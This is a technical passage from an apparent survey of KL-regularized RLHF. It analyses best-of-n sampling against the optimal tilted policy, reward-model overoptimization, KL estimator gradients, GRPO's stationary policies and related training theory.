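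DPO and related methods show a similar rise and fall, although they don't use a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested DPO and two variants with other loss functions, IPO and SLiC. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of β. They took the true reward to be how often GPT-4 preferred a model's summary to the one in the dataset.

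For all three methods, this win rate generally rose and then fell as the divergence grew. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no decline with IPO. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results with half the error of a quadratic in KL. A quadratic in d, which is their best-of-n formula apart from a constant, fitted about as well. The data therefore support a rise and fall in √KL but don't show which of the two formulas is better.

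The training path also mattered. With small β, most of the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best within the first quarter of a single pass through the data, then got worse as their divergence grew. Some of this may be movement along the same curve. But each β has only one optimal policy for a given reward, so the optimum cannot predict which better policies a run will pass through before reaching a worse one. The usual training measures also failed to show the decline. For DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relation between the win rate and how often the implicit reward ranked preference pairs correctly.

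## Best-of-n compared with the optimal policy

Best-of-n sampling uses no KL penalty and no training, but in the comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues it came close to the frontier of optimal policies, while PPO and GRPO stayed well below it. This is partly because best-of-n is itself an optimal policy for a different reward.

### The reward that best-of-n maximizes

Suppose that no two responses have the same reward, and that each response is so unlikely that n draws practically never contain it twice. Let F(r) be the share of reference responses that score below r. Best-of-n returns a response y when one of the draws is y and the other n − 1 all score lower. Any of the n draws could be the winner, so

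π_n(y) = π_ref(y) × n F(r(y))^(n−1).

Since F^(n−1) equals exp[(n − 1) log F], the best-of-n distribution is a tilted distribution with log F as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1). Its normalizing constant is 1/n, because F is uniform between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) derives this result and uses it to train models that imitate best-of-n but need only one sample per prompt. It also uses the fact that applying best-of-n twice gives best-of-n². Ten rounds of imitating best-of-2, each starting from the previous round's model, therefore have best-of-1,024 as their target.

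The new reward depends only on how responses rank, not on the gaps between their scores. It is 0 for the top response, −0.01 for one that beats 99% of the others, −0.69 for the median and −4.6 for one that beats only 1%. Most of its range separates bad responses from middling ones. Sessa and colleagues conjecture that this makes errors in the reward model harder to exploit, since a bad response wrongly ranked at the top gets barely more reward than a good one. But that protection fades as n grows. At n = 1,000, best-of-n multiplies the probability of a response at the very top by 1,000 and that of one at the 99th percentile by only 0.04.

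For responses with sizeable probabilities, the exact probability that best-of-n returns y is the share of reference responses scoring at or below y, raised to the power n, minus the share scoring strictly below y, raised to the power n. Responses A, B and C from the earlier example have reference probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and rewards 0, 1 and 2. Best-of-4 returns them with probabilities 0.240, 0.416 and 0.344, for an average reward of 1.104 at a divergence of 0.473 nats. The optimal policy at the same divergence has β ≈ 0.85, probabilities of 0.292, 0.270 and 0.438, and an average reward of 1.146. Its average reward is higher because part of best-of-4's divergence comes from shifting probability from A to B, whereas the optimal policy shifts more to C.

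### Divergence and win rate

Under best-of-n, F is the largest of n random numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1, and the average logarithm of that number is −1/n. The divergence from the reference is the average of log[n F^(n−1)], so

KL(π_n || π_ref) = log n − (n − 1)/n.

The reward does not appear in this formula. Doubling n adds at most about 0.7 nats, and even 1,000 samples reach only 5.9 nats.

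The win rate is the probability that a policy's response outscores a fresh response from the reference policy, with a tie counting as half a win. Without ties, the win rate of best-of-n is n/(n + 1). Its n candidates and the opponent's response are n + 1 independent draws from the reference policy, so each is equally likely to score highest, and best-of-n wins unless the opponent's response does.

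The table compares best-of-n with the best any policy can do at the same divergence, first for win rate and then for the gain in average reward when rewards are normal with standard deviation 1.

| n | KL (nats) | Win rate | Best win rate at that KL | Gain in reward | Best gain at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.667 | 0.676 | 0.56 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.636 | 0.800 | 0.804 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
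| 16 | 1.835 | 0.941 | 0.941 | 1.77 | 1.92 |
| 1,000 | 5.909 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 3.24 | 3.44 |

For win rate, best-of-n is practically optimal from n = 4 onwards. The best policy for win rate tilts the reference by F, while best-of-n tilts it by log F. Both policies put most of their probability where F is near 1, and log F is close to F − 1 there.

For normal rewards, best-of-n achieves a little over 90% of the possible gain, and its rewards vary much less than the optimal policy's. At n = 16 their standard deviation is about 0.54, while the optimal policy keeps the original standard deviation of 1. Best-of-16's average reward is 0.15 below the optimum, which by the identity for a fixed KL budget means that it is about 0.29 nats from the optimal policy.

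*Sample, Don't Search* (2025) approximates best-of-n, under strong assumptions, by a tilted distribution for the original reward. Apart from a correction term, its β is σ/√(2 log n), where σ is the standard deviation of the reward. Under this approximation, squaring the number of samples lowers β only by a factor of √2, so best-of-n needs a very large number of samples to match the effect of a small β.

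### Why the KL formula is only an upper bound

Many papers, including the one by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, used log n − (n − 1)/n as the exact divergence. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) proves that in general it is only an upper bound. The paper's counterexample has two equally likely responses, one better than the other. Best-of-n returns the better one with probability 1 − 1/2ⁿ, so its divergence never exceeds ln 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases.

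Mroueh treats each draw as a random percentile, which is then mapped to the response at that percentile. The KL divergence between the highest of n percentiles and a single random percentile is exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. When one response covers a range of percentiles, the mapping merges them, and merging outcomes can never increase a KL divergence. The formula is therefore an upper bound on the divergence for the responses, and it is exact only if the mapping doesn't reduce the divergence.

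Beirami and colleagues bound the error by 2n(n − 1) times the probability that two draws from the reference policy are identical. If that probability is one in a million, the formula is off by less than 0.0005 nats at n = 16. The formula is therefore accurate for long open-ended responses, but it can be badly wrong for short factual answers. With a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and prompts such as "What is the capital of France?", it was already loose at around 20 samples. The error always makes best-of-n look less efficient than it is in published curves that use the formula.

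Verifiable rewards are an extreme case, because nearly all responses tie. If best-of-n breaks ties at random, it only shifts probability from wrong answers to correct ones and keeps the reference proportions within each group. The optimal policy does the same. So with a reward of 0 or 1, best-of-n lies exactly on the frontier, at some β.

However, the matching β varies from prompt to prompt. If the reference policy is right 20% of the time, best-of-4 is right 59% of the time, which matches the optimal policy for β ≈ 0.57. The KL divergence of best-of-4 from the reference policy is then 0.365 nats, whereas the formula gives 0.636. On a prompt that the reference policy gets right 90% of the time, best-of-4 matches β ≈ 0.14, and at 1% it matches β ≈ 0.71. A fixed n therefore acts like a weak penalty on easy prompts and a strong one on hard prompts. On very hard prompts, best-of-n multiplies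 the odds of a correct answer by only about n, far less than the optimal policy does at a small β.

### Extreme rewards

Log F never exceeds zero, so best-of-n always corresponds to an optimal policy for log F, even where the original reward has no optimal policy at any β. But its average reward can fall far short of what the same divergence allows. In the earlier example, where rewards exceed t with probability 1/t³ under the reference policy, best-of-1,000 raises the average reward from 1.5 to about 13.5, using 5.9 nats. A policy that makes extreme responses more likely, but still rare, can gain 10 with less than 0.1 nats, and its possible gain has no limit.

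If the high scores are errors, this inefficiency offers some protection against them. For rewards whose tails fall like exp(−t^θ) with θ below 1, Zhang and colleagues show that the average reward of best-of-n grows no faster than a multiple of (log n)^(1/θ).

The protection depends on which divergence is used. Mroueh derives the corresponding formulas for other measures, and KL in the opposite direction, KL(π_ref || π_n), is n − 1 − log n. At n = 1,000 this is 992 nats, because best-of-n almost never returns the low-scoring responses that the reference policy produces often.

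### Long responses

Yang and colleagues compare best-of-n with the optimal policy as responses get longer. They assume that tokens are drawn independently from the same distribution and that the reward is a sum over tokens. They allow the policy a divergence of δ nats per token and let n grow as exp(mδ), where m is the number of tokens. Under these assumptions, best-of-n and the optimal policy with that budget have asymptotically equal average rewards, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the two distributions are close.

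Best-of-n and the optimal policy both change a response's probability only according to its reward, so among responses with the same reward both keep the reference proportions. They can differ only in how often they reach each level of reward. In a long response the random variation between tokens averages out, so nearly every response from the optimal policy has about the same reward per token. Best-of-n with n = exp(mδ) concentrates near the same level, because that is the highest that n draws are likely to reach.

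In one of the paper's examples, with a three-token vocabulary and ten-token responses, a KL budget of 0.11 nats per token corresponds to n ≈ 3. The average mix of tokens from best-of-3 was already very close to the optimal policy's.

"Close" here has to mean close per token, because the total divergence keeps growing. With normal rewards, the total divergence of best-of-n from the optimal policy at the same KL budget is 0.29 nats at n = 16, 0.68 at n = 1,000 and about 1.0 at a million. It grows roughly like half the logarithm of the response length, much more slowly than the length itself, so the divergence per token shrinks to zero. The number of samples needed is also far too large to be practical, since a budget of 0.1 nats per token over 500 tokens requires e^50 draws, or about 5 × 10²¹. For realistic n and long responses, best-of-n stays within a few nats of the reference policy.

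Balasundaram and Rameshwar (2026), in *The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory*, drop the assumption of independent tokens. They let each step depend on a fixed window of earlier tokens and let the reward be a sum of terms that each involve two neighboring windows. This allows a penalty on repeated words but not a check of the final answer. They prove that the divergence per token between best-of-n and the optimal policy still goes to zero when n = exp(mδ). Their result requires responses that are very long compared with the model's memory, but a modern language model can usually condition each token on the whole response so far.

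They also show that, for a single choice without ties, the two policies coincide exactly only if rewards have a maximum and fall short of it by an exponentially distributed amount. In that case log F is linear in the reward, and if the average shortfall is s, best-of-n is the optimal policy at β = s/(n − 1). For a finite vocabulary of d equally likely responses with rewards of this shape, the match is approximate, and the divergence shrinks like 1/d².

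A bound by Mroueh might seem to give closeness for realistic n as well. For rewards between −M and M and a KL budget of Δ = log n, it limits the divergence of best-of-n from the optimal policy to

√(2π) × (M/β) × (e^(2M/β) − 1) × e^(−Δ/2).

The last factor shrinks as the budget grows, but β has to shrink too. The optimal policy's divergence cannot exceed 2M/β, so the factor e^(2M/β) is at least e^Δ whenever the policy uses its whole budget. The bound therefore grows with n and cannot be used to show that the two policies converge.

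### Soft best-of-n

The method described earlier, which picks one of n responses with probability proportional to exp(r/β), is called soft best-of-n. It approaches the optimal policy for the original reward as n grows. A very small β gives ordinary best-of-n, and a very large β gives the reference policy.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that for a fixed β the resulting policy, π_soft, satisfies

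KL(π* || π_soft) ≤ log(1 + v/n),

where v is the variance of exp(r/β) under the reference policy, divided by Z². In the example with A, B and C at β = 1, v is 0.943. The bound is 0.21 nats at n = 4, 0.057 at n = 16 and 0.009 at n = 100. No faster rate than 1/n is possible in general.

The constant v can be very large when β is small. For rewards between 0 and 1, the paper bounds the divergence by sinh²(1/(2β))/n. At β = 0.1, this bound falls to 0.1 nats only with about 55,000 samples. With few samples and a small β, soft best-of-n behaves much like ordinary best-of-n.

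The gain from softening is largest when rewards are unevenly spaced. One example in the paper has three responses with reference probabilities 0.75, 0.2 and 0.05 and rewards 0.016, 0.164 and 0.820. Best-of-4 mostly replaces the worst response with the middle one, which is hardly better. Its average reward is 0.239, against 0.318 for the optimal policy at the same divergence, so it gets only about two thirds of the possible gain over the reference. In this example, best-of-n approaches the frontier only at around 50 samples, whereas soft best-of-n can stay near it throughout if one chooses β and n together.

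Phan and colleagues add that soft best-of-n never moves farther from the reference policy than the optimal policy for the same β does, even if rewards are unbounded. They also give a practical estimate of this distance, which is log n minus the entropy of the selection probabilities, averaged over batches of candidates. The estimate is an upper bound on soft best-of-n's divergence from the reference policy, and it exceeds the optimal policy's divergence by at most log 2.

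### The dispute over flawed rewards

So far we have assumed that the reward is correct. When the reward is only a proxy, best-of-n with a large n can select for the proxy's errors, as in the overoptimization curves of Gao and colleagues. Theorists disagree about whether best-of-n with a well-chosen n is still the right method.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, judge a policy by its average true reward. They assume the proxy has a mean squared error of ε² on responses from the reference policy. Best-of-n makes no response more than n times as likely as it is under the reference policy, so the mean squared error on the responses it returns is at most nε², and the average error is at most √n × ε.

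Best-of-n can nearly reach this limit. Let ε = 0.01, and suppose the proxy overrates 1% of responses by 0.1 and is exact on the rest. Best-of-100 draws at least one overrated response 63% of the time. If the error gives that response the highest proxy score, the user loses up to 0.1 in true reward.

A small n avoids such errors but may miss good responses. How often it misses them depends on C, the coverage coefficient of a good comparison policy, which also appeared in the analysis of χPO. Huang and colleagues prove that no method can guarantee a shortfall below about √C × ε relative to the comparison policy. Even with the best choice of n, the bound on best-of-n's shortfall shrinks only like ε^(2/3), and they construct problems where the shortfall is that large. Ignoring constants and logarithms, an error of 0.001 then means a shortfall of 0.01 instead of 0.001.

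Their alternative, called InferenceTimePessimism, samples from the optimal policy under a chi-squared penalty, which multiplies reference probabilities by (r − c)/β, cut off at zero. The algorithm works in two stages:

1. It draws N responses and finds the c for which these factors average 1.
2. It draws new responses one at a time, accepts each with a probability proportional to its factor, and returns the first one accepted.

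With a suitable β, this method matches the best possible guarantee. The number of samples it needs grows like 1/β, because the factors rise only linearly with the reward, and drawing more samples doesn't weaken the guarantee. In best-of-n, by contrast, n controls both the amount of computation and the degree of caution. The suitable β depends on C and ε, which developers usually don't know.

In tests on school mathematics problems with an OpenAssistant reward model, the accuracy of best-of-n rose and then fell as n grew, while the new method's accuracy rose and then stayed roughly level.

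Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, reach the opposite conclusion. They judge a policy by its win rate against the reference policy under the true reward, and measure the proxy's error by ε, the share of pairs of reference responses that the proxy and the true reward rank differently. Best-of-n's win rate under the proxy then differs from its true win rate by at most nε. Its shortfall against a comparison policy is at most, up to a constant, nε log(1/ε) plus a term for the part of that policy that about n samples can't cover. They also prove that no method that only samples and scores responses can improve on this in the worst case, except by removing the logarithm, so best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to that factor.

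Both theorems can be true because they describe different problems. Three cases show how far apart the assumptions are:

- A proxy equal to one hundredth of the true reward ranks every pair correctly. Sriraman and Block count its error as zero, and best-of-n works perfectly with it. Its squared error can be large, and the chi-squared method with an unchanged β would stay much too close to the reference policy.
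- Suppose that all true rewards lie within 0.01 of one another and the proxy ranks them in exactly the reverse order. The squared error can be tiny, and best-of-n loses at most 0.01 in average reward. But best-of-4 now returns the worst of four responses, and its true win rate is 20%.
- Suppose that one response in a thousand is worth 1 and the rest are worth almost nothing. A policy that misses the rare response loses nearly all the available reward, yet it can still win 99.9% of comparisons.

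The third case is close to the main point of dispute. Huang and colleagues prove their lower bounds using small sets of responses with low probability and high reward, and Sriraman and Block observe that such sets hardly affect the win rate. These rare responses matter to someone looking for a proof or a drug candidate, but someone choosing between two drafts of an email may only care which is better.

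Sriraman and Block go further and doubt that a numerical reward means anything when the only data are comparisons. This seems too strong. Under the Bradley–Terry model, labelers agree more often when the gap in quality is larger, so comparisons carry information about the size of the gap. A win rate also doesn't measure how bad the losses are, so a policy that writes something dangerous 1% of the time lowers its win rate by at most about one percentage point.

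The two papers agree about binary rewards, where average reward and win rate differ only by a constant and a scale factor. The natural comparison policy in this case is the reference policy conditioned on being correct. It multiplies no response's probability by more than 1/A, where A is the reference policy's accuracy. Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-n with a tuned n is optimal, up to a logarithm, when such a uniform limit is of the same size as C.

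Both guarantees are weak for ordinary reward models. If a proxy misranks 5% of pairs, nε is 0.8 at n = 16, while the win rate cannot exceed 1. The theorems compare worst cases, and real errors need not fall where they do the most damage. Sriraman and Block point out that in Huang and colleagues' experiments, tuned best-of-n mostly beat the chi-squared method, either in quality or in the number of samples needed. Huang and colleagues report several cases where the chi-squared method reached a higher peak.

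Both sides also accept that best-of-n gets worse when n is too large, so Sriraman and Block propose their own variant. It draws N responses and returns a random one from the top 1/M by proxy score. M controls how cautious the selection is, and a larger N only makes the cut-off more precise. Sriraman and Block prove that this variant keeps the optimal guarantee for win rate, and that the chi-squared method can do worse by an arbitrarily large factor on that measure.

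Soft best-of-n is a third remedy, because its divergence stays below that of the optimal policy for the proxy however many samples one draws. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues, 2025) finds in theory and in experiments that this smoothing helps most when the proxy is poor.

The variant with a cut-off is more robust, but it needs more divergence to reach the same win rate. In the limit of many samples, it returns the reference policy conditioned on scoring in the top 1/M. This distribution, which Beirami and colleagues analyze under another name, has a divergence of log M and a win rate of 1 − 1/(2M). If the proxy is correct, its win rate at a divergence of 0.636 nats is 0.735, compared with 0.800 for best-of-4.

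## Whether RLHF training reaches the optimal policy

PPO and GRPO stayed well below the frontier in the comparison by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, so at least one of the five premises must fail for them. Limited networks may explain part of the gap. The algorithm may also stop short of the maximum of J, or it may optimize something other than J. This last possibility is easy to overlook because it can depend on where the code puts the KL penalty.

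### Estimating the penalty from samples

Nobody can sum over every possible response, so training code estimates KL(π || π_ref) from responses that the current policy π has just written. For a sampled response y, let ρ = π_ref(y)/π(y). John Schulman, the first author of the PPO paper, described three estimators in an informal note:

- k1 = −ln ρ
- k2 = ½(ln ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

The average of k1 over responses from π is the KL divergence by definition. The average of k3 is the same, because ρ averages 1 under π, but k3 is never negative and usually varies less from sample to sample. The average of k2 only approximates the KL divergence.

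In the first two-response example, the reference policy gives A a probability of 80% and B 20%, and the new policy gives each 50%. The last column below shows the average slope a program computes when it puts the estimator in the loss and differentiates it with respect to the log-odds of B.

| Estimator | Value for A | Value for B | Average value | Average slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.470 | 0.916 | 0.223 | 0 |
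| k2 | 0.110 | 0.420 | 0.265 | 0.347 |
| k3 | 0.130 | 0.316 | 0.223 | 0.300 |

The true divergence is 0.223 nats, which k1 and k3 match but k2 does not. Its true slope is 0.347, which only k2 matches.

Changing the policy changes the KL divergence through both the log-ratio of each response and how often the policy writes that response. Differentiating an estimate for a response already written captures only the first effect. For k1, this effect averages to zero, so putting k1 in the loss adds noise but no penalty. For k3, it averages to the gradient of the forward KL, KL(π_ref || π). *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* proves these results in general for k1, k2 and k3.

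The original GRPO puts k3 in the loss, so its penalty acts like forward KL. Forward KL barely penalizes a policy for favoring a rare response with a mistakenly high reward.

Subtracting the estimate from the reward, as PPO implementations usually do, captures only the second effect. This is correct for k1, where the second effect is the whole gradient, but it is a serious mistake for k3. In the example, k3 gives a slope of 0.047 instead of 0.347, and the slope changes sign as the policy moves farther from the reference. Once the policy outputs B 90% of the time, k3 penalizes A by 4.92 and B by only 0.73, because A is now much rarer than under the reference. Training then makes A rarer still. At the same point, k1 gives A a bonus of 2.08 and penalizes B by 1.50, which moves the policy back toward the reference.

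Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, tested k1 and k3 each in the reward and in the loss. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on competition mathematics with β between 0.05 and 1. With k3 in the reward, every run collapsed partly or completely, as the calculation would suggest. With k1 in the loss, several runs became unstable, and the stable ones did about as well as runs without a penalty. Training was stable with k1 in the reward and with k3 in the loss.

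Of these two, k1 in the reward gave better models. At β = 0.05, Qwen's scores were on average 6% higher in relative terms on mathematics and 19% higher on college science questions than with k3 in the loss. For Llama the gains were 16% and 4%. It is less clear that the correct gradient caused these gains, because the two penalties differ in strength at the same β. Both methods scored higher when β was smaller, so a weaker penalty would also have raised scores.

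### Penalties on single tokens

Language-model code usually applies an estimator to each token and adds up the results. Even with a correct estimator, this loss omits each token's effect on the penalties for later tokens. In the gradient of J, the penalty on each token is its own log-ratio plus those of all later tokens, but the token-by-token loss includes only the token's own log-ratio.

In the earlier example with responses A, B and C, where B and C share a first token, the optimal policy at β = 1 produces the shared token 64.7% of the time. Training with a token-by-token loss gives the correct probabilities for the second token, so the policy continues to C 57.6% of the time. This adds a KL penalty of 0.123 nats, which the loss does not subtract from the value of the first token. The value of the shared token is then 1.576, the average reward that follows it, instead of 1.453, and the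 policy produces it 67.5% of the time. In a long response, the omitted penalty can be tens of nats.

Researchers disagree about whether to fix this. *On a few pitfalls* describes an experiment that trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing only the KL divergence. The model improved little with a token-by-token k3 loss, more with a correct token-by-token loss, and most with the full gradient, especially with techniques that reduce the gradient's noise. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds the later log-ratios to GRPO and reports higher pass@16 and less drift from the reference in its main large-model setting.

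*EMA Policy Gradient* (Zhang and Ba, 2026) recommends the opposite for reasoning models, because it finds that the full penalty does not help when responses are long and rewards are reliable. Both findings could be correct. The full gradient is the right one for J, but it sums the noise of hundreds of tokens, and benchmark accuracy is not J. However, a run that follows this recommendation does not optimize toward the tilted distribution, so the tilted distribution is a less reliable prediction of the trained model.

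### What GRPO converges to

GRPO also changes the reward. It divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the rewards in the group, which looks like a harmless rescaling. Vojnovic and Yun (2025), in *What is the Alignment Objective of GRPO?*, worked out its effect by looking for stationary policies, meaning policies that GRPO's own update leaves unchanged. They ignore clipping, which has no effect when steps are small. For large groups, a stationary policy satisfies

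π(y) = π_ref(y) / (1 − [r(y) − r̄]/(βσ)),

where r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the reward under π itself. This is the optimal policy for a forward KL penalty, except that the penalty weight is βσ instead of β. As the policy becomes more consistent, σ shrinks and the penalty weakens.

With a verifiable reward, σ is √(p(1 − p)), where p is the policy's accuracy. If the reference accuracy is A, the equation becomes β(p − A) = √(p(1 − p)). The table compares the solution p with the accuracy of the tilted distribution.

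| Reference accuracy | Tilted, β = 1 | GRPO, β = 1 | Tilted, β = 0.25 | GRPO, β = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40.5% | 67.0% | 93.2% | 96.2% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 51.0% | 35.5% | 94.2% |
| 1 in a million | 0.0003% | 50.0% | 0.005% | 94.1% |

GRPO's stationary accuracy is at least 1/(1 + β²) as long as the reference policy has some chance of being right, however small. At β = 0.04, the coefficient in *DeepSeekMath*, this bound is 99.8%. The tilted distribution is also nearly always right at that β for all three prompts, so the two differ most when β is large and the prompt is hard.

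When GRPO uses groups of two responses, dividing by the standard deviation removes the size of the reward gap. The better response gets an advantage of 1 and the worse one −1 whether their rewards differ by 0.01 or by 100, so GRPO uses only the ranking, as best-of-n does.

Yao and colleagues describe the normalization as a change of objective. With binary rewards and large groups, GRPO's reward gradient is the gradient of 2 arcsin √p instead of p. The slope of this function is about 10 at an accuracy of 1% and 2 at 50%, so hard prompts get more weight than they do in J. They add that GRPO can't simply subtract the KL estimate from the reward, as PPO does, before normalizing, because the division would also rescale the penalty by a different amount for each prompt.

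Correcting only the KL estimator does not restore the tilted distribution. Near p = 1, the slope of 2 arcsin √p grows like 1/√(1 − p), while the slope of the KL penalty grows only logarithmically, so the penalty can't stop the policy from eliminating wrong answers. If the reference accuracy is 20%, every β below about 0.9 gives a policy that is always right. At larger β there can be more than one stationary policy, as Vojnovic and Yun also note.

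Training recovers the tilted distribution if it both uses a correct KL gradient and subtracts the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The effective β is still slightly too large, because the group mean includes the response being scored, which multiplies the reward term by 1 − 1/G for groups of size G. With groups of 64, the policy is optimal for a β about 1.6% larger than the one set in the code.

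### Dropping the penalty

Many runs avoid these problems by omitting the KL term. According to *ARMOR* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2026), DAPO, a widely used successor to GRPO, removes the term, and DeepSeek-R1 used a coefficient of only 0.001. At β = 0 the objective no longer singles out one policy, so the outcome depends on the update rule.

Suppose a prompt has two correct answers, with reference probabilities of 19% and 1%, and one wrong answer with 80%. Each answer has its own adjustable score, probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the scores, and training follows the exact gradient of average reward. The gradient for each score is the answer's probability times its advantage, so the common correct answer's score rises faster than the rare one's. The ratio of their probabilities starts at 19:1, reaches about 109:1 at 90% accuracy and about 360:1 at 99%, and then keeps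 growing more and more slowly.

If each step instead changes every log-probability in proportion to the answer's advantage, the ratio stays at 19:1 and the policy approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct. The natural gradient makes this kind of update because it measures the size of a step by KL divergence instead of by distance between parameters. The two runs have the same objective and starting point, but they end with different policies because their update rules differ.

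A KL term can also stabilize training, a benefit unrelated to the optimum it defines. In large training runs, the model that generates the samples often lags several updates behind the model being trained. Shah and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on arithmetic puzzles with this kind of lag and found that training was unstable without a penalty. With β = 0.005, either k1 in the reward or k3 in the loss stabilized it, although both have biased gradients when the samples come from an older version of the model.

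### Moving the reference

Some methods keep the penalty but periodically replace the reference policy with the current one. If each round reaches its optimum exactly, the first round ends at π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β). The second round tilts π₁ by the same factor, and so on. After T rounds,

π_T(y) = π_ref(y) exp(T r(y)/β) / Z_T,

where Z_T makes the probabilities sum to 1. This is the optimal policy for the original reference with a penalty weight of β/T. (If β changes between rounds, the values of 1/β add up.)

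With rewards 0, 1 and 2 and β = 10, the first round moves the policy only 0.002 nats from the reference. A hundred such rounds give the optimum for β = 0.1, which answers C more than 99.9% of the time and is 2.3 nats from the original model. A β of 10 in the configuration file therefore doesn't mean that the final policy is close to the original model.

Resets can also remove the optimum. When rewards are exponentially distributed with mean 1, the optimal policy at β = 2 has a mean reward of 2. After one reset, the effective β is 1, and J has no maximum.

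Zhang and Ba replace the reference gradually. Their reference is an exponential moving average of the model's weights, which keeps a fraction η of its old value at each step and takes the rest from the current model. They derive how far the model runs ahead of this average when the reward gradient is steady. Let a be the learning rate and λ the curvature of the KL divergence in the direction of motion. Their formula implies that the penalty slows the model to a fraction

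(1 − η) / (1 − η + aβλ)

of its speed without a penalty. With a fixed reference, η is 1 and the model eventually stops. With a moving one it never stops while the gradient lasts, so the penalty limits speed and not distance. Combined with a less noisy KL estimator, the moving reference raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems, from 50.8% with GRPO to 53.9%.

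Huang and colleagues used a reset to study a different failure. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with DAPO until its accuracy on AIME 2024 peaked, made that checkpoint the reference, and continued training with β between 0.001 and 1. Up to β = 0.1, the penalty only delayed the decline in accuracy. At β = 1, accuracy stayed stable but hardly improved. The training reward kept rising in the run without a penalty, so the decline in accuracy is a failure to generalize to new problems, which J for the training prompts does not measure.

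They blame the direction of the KL penalty. As evidence, they report that a larger β greatly reduced KL(π || π_ref) but had much less effect on KL(π_ref || π), which is large when the policy drops responses that the reference often writes. However, the exact optimum shows the same asymmetry. If the reference accuracy is 20%, the optimal policy at β = 0.1 has a KL(π || π_ref) of 1.61 nats and a KL(π_ref || π) of 6.39 nats, only because it has dropped wrong answers. A large KL(π_ref || π) is therefore evidence that a model has lost good solutions only if it is measured among correct responses.

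### Slow learning and missing samples

Even if the code computes the right gradient, training may take far too long. The gradient of average reward is close to zero when the policy's responses all score about the same, even if much better responses exist. Razin and colleagues (2025) examined this cause of slow learning in RLHF.

If one parameter controls the log-odds of a correct answer and there is no KL penalty, accuracy p rises at a rate of p²(1 − p)² under the exact gradient. Dividing by the standard deviation of the reward, as GRPO does, changes the rate to [p(1 − p)]^1.5. The table gives the training time needed to reach 50% accuracy at a fixed learning rate, and the chance that a group of 64 samples contains at least one correct answer.

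| Starting accuracy | Plain gradient | Normalized gradient | Groups of 64 with a correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 13 | 5 | 99.9% |
| 1% | 108 | 20 | 47% |
| 1 in a million | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.006% |

At β = 0.04 the optimal policy solves each of the three prompts more than 99.9% of the time, but their training times differ by a factor of 75,000 with the plain gradient. Normalization helps a lot in theory, but only by giving more weight to correct answers when they appear. On the hardest prompt, it takes about 16,000 groups for a correct answer to appear.

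The scale of the reward can matter in the same way. Dividing all rewards and β by ten leaves the optimal policy unchanged but makes the gradient of J ten times smaller. Common optimizers such as Adam adjust their step sizes and largely cancel this uniform change, but they can't cancel differences in scale between prompts, because the prompts share the same weights.

Some delay comes from learning the reward. Kang assumes that each policy update is exact and asks how many human comparisons are needed. If the best response beats all others by a clear margin, the expected loss from picking the response with the highest learned reward falls exponentially with the number of comparisons. The known upper bound on the shortfall in J falls only in inverse proportion to that number. A system can therefore identify the best response long before it assigns the right probabilities to all the others.

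### Measuring the distance to the optimum

The identity behind the closed form also measures how far a trained policy is from π*:

KL(π || π*) = log Z − J(π)/β.

One can estimate J(π) from samples of the trained policy, but log Z is harder to estimate. Averaging exp(r/β) over samples from the reference policy and taking the log underestimates log Z on average, because the samples usually miss rare high-reward responses. This makes the trained policy appear closer to the optimum than it is. Zhao and colleagues (2024) bounded Z more tightly with twisted sequential Monte Carlo, which steers samples toward the target distribution as they are generated.

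In a small enough problem, π* can be computed exactly. *On a few pitfalls* did this with 100 possible responses and random reference probabilities and rewards. It averaged 100 runs, each of which started at the reference policy and estimated gradients from 4 samples per step. With a correct KL gradient, the policy moved towards π* but leveled off before reaching it. It came closer with 16 or 64 samples per step. The learning rate was constant, so noisy steps probably kept the policy moving around the optimum. With k1 or k3 in the loss, the policy ended no closer to π* than it had started, and the k3 runs approached the forward KL optimum.

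Z is also easy to compute with verifiable rewards, since log Z = ln(1 − A + A e^(1/β)), where A is the reference accuracy. Suppose A is 20%, β is 0.04, and a trained policy is right 90% of the time at a divergence of 1.5 nats from the reference. Then log Z is 23.4, and the policy is 23.4 − 22.5 + 1.5 = 2.4 nats from the optimum. Each percentage point of accuracy below 100% contributes 0.25 nats. At β = 0.001, each contributes 10 nats, so a policy that is right 75% of the time is roughly 250 nats from its optimum. With such small penalties, we can learn little more from the optimum than that the model should always be right.

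### Algorithms built on the closed form

Two algorithms use the formula for the optimal policy directly, which might be expected to bring them closer to it. Brantley, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerating RL for LLM Reasoning with Optimal Advantage Regression*, introduce A*-PO. For each training prompt, it first draws 8 responses from the reference policy and estimates the best value, V* = β log Z. It then samples one response at a time from the current policy and adjusts the policy to reduce

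(β log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] − [r(y) − V*])².

Only π* makes this zero for every response.

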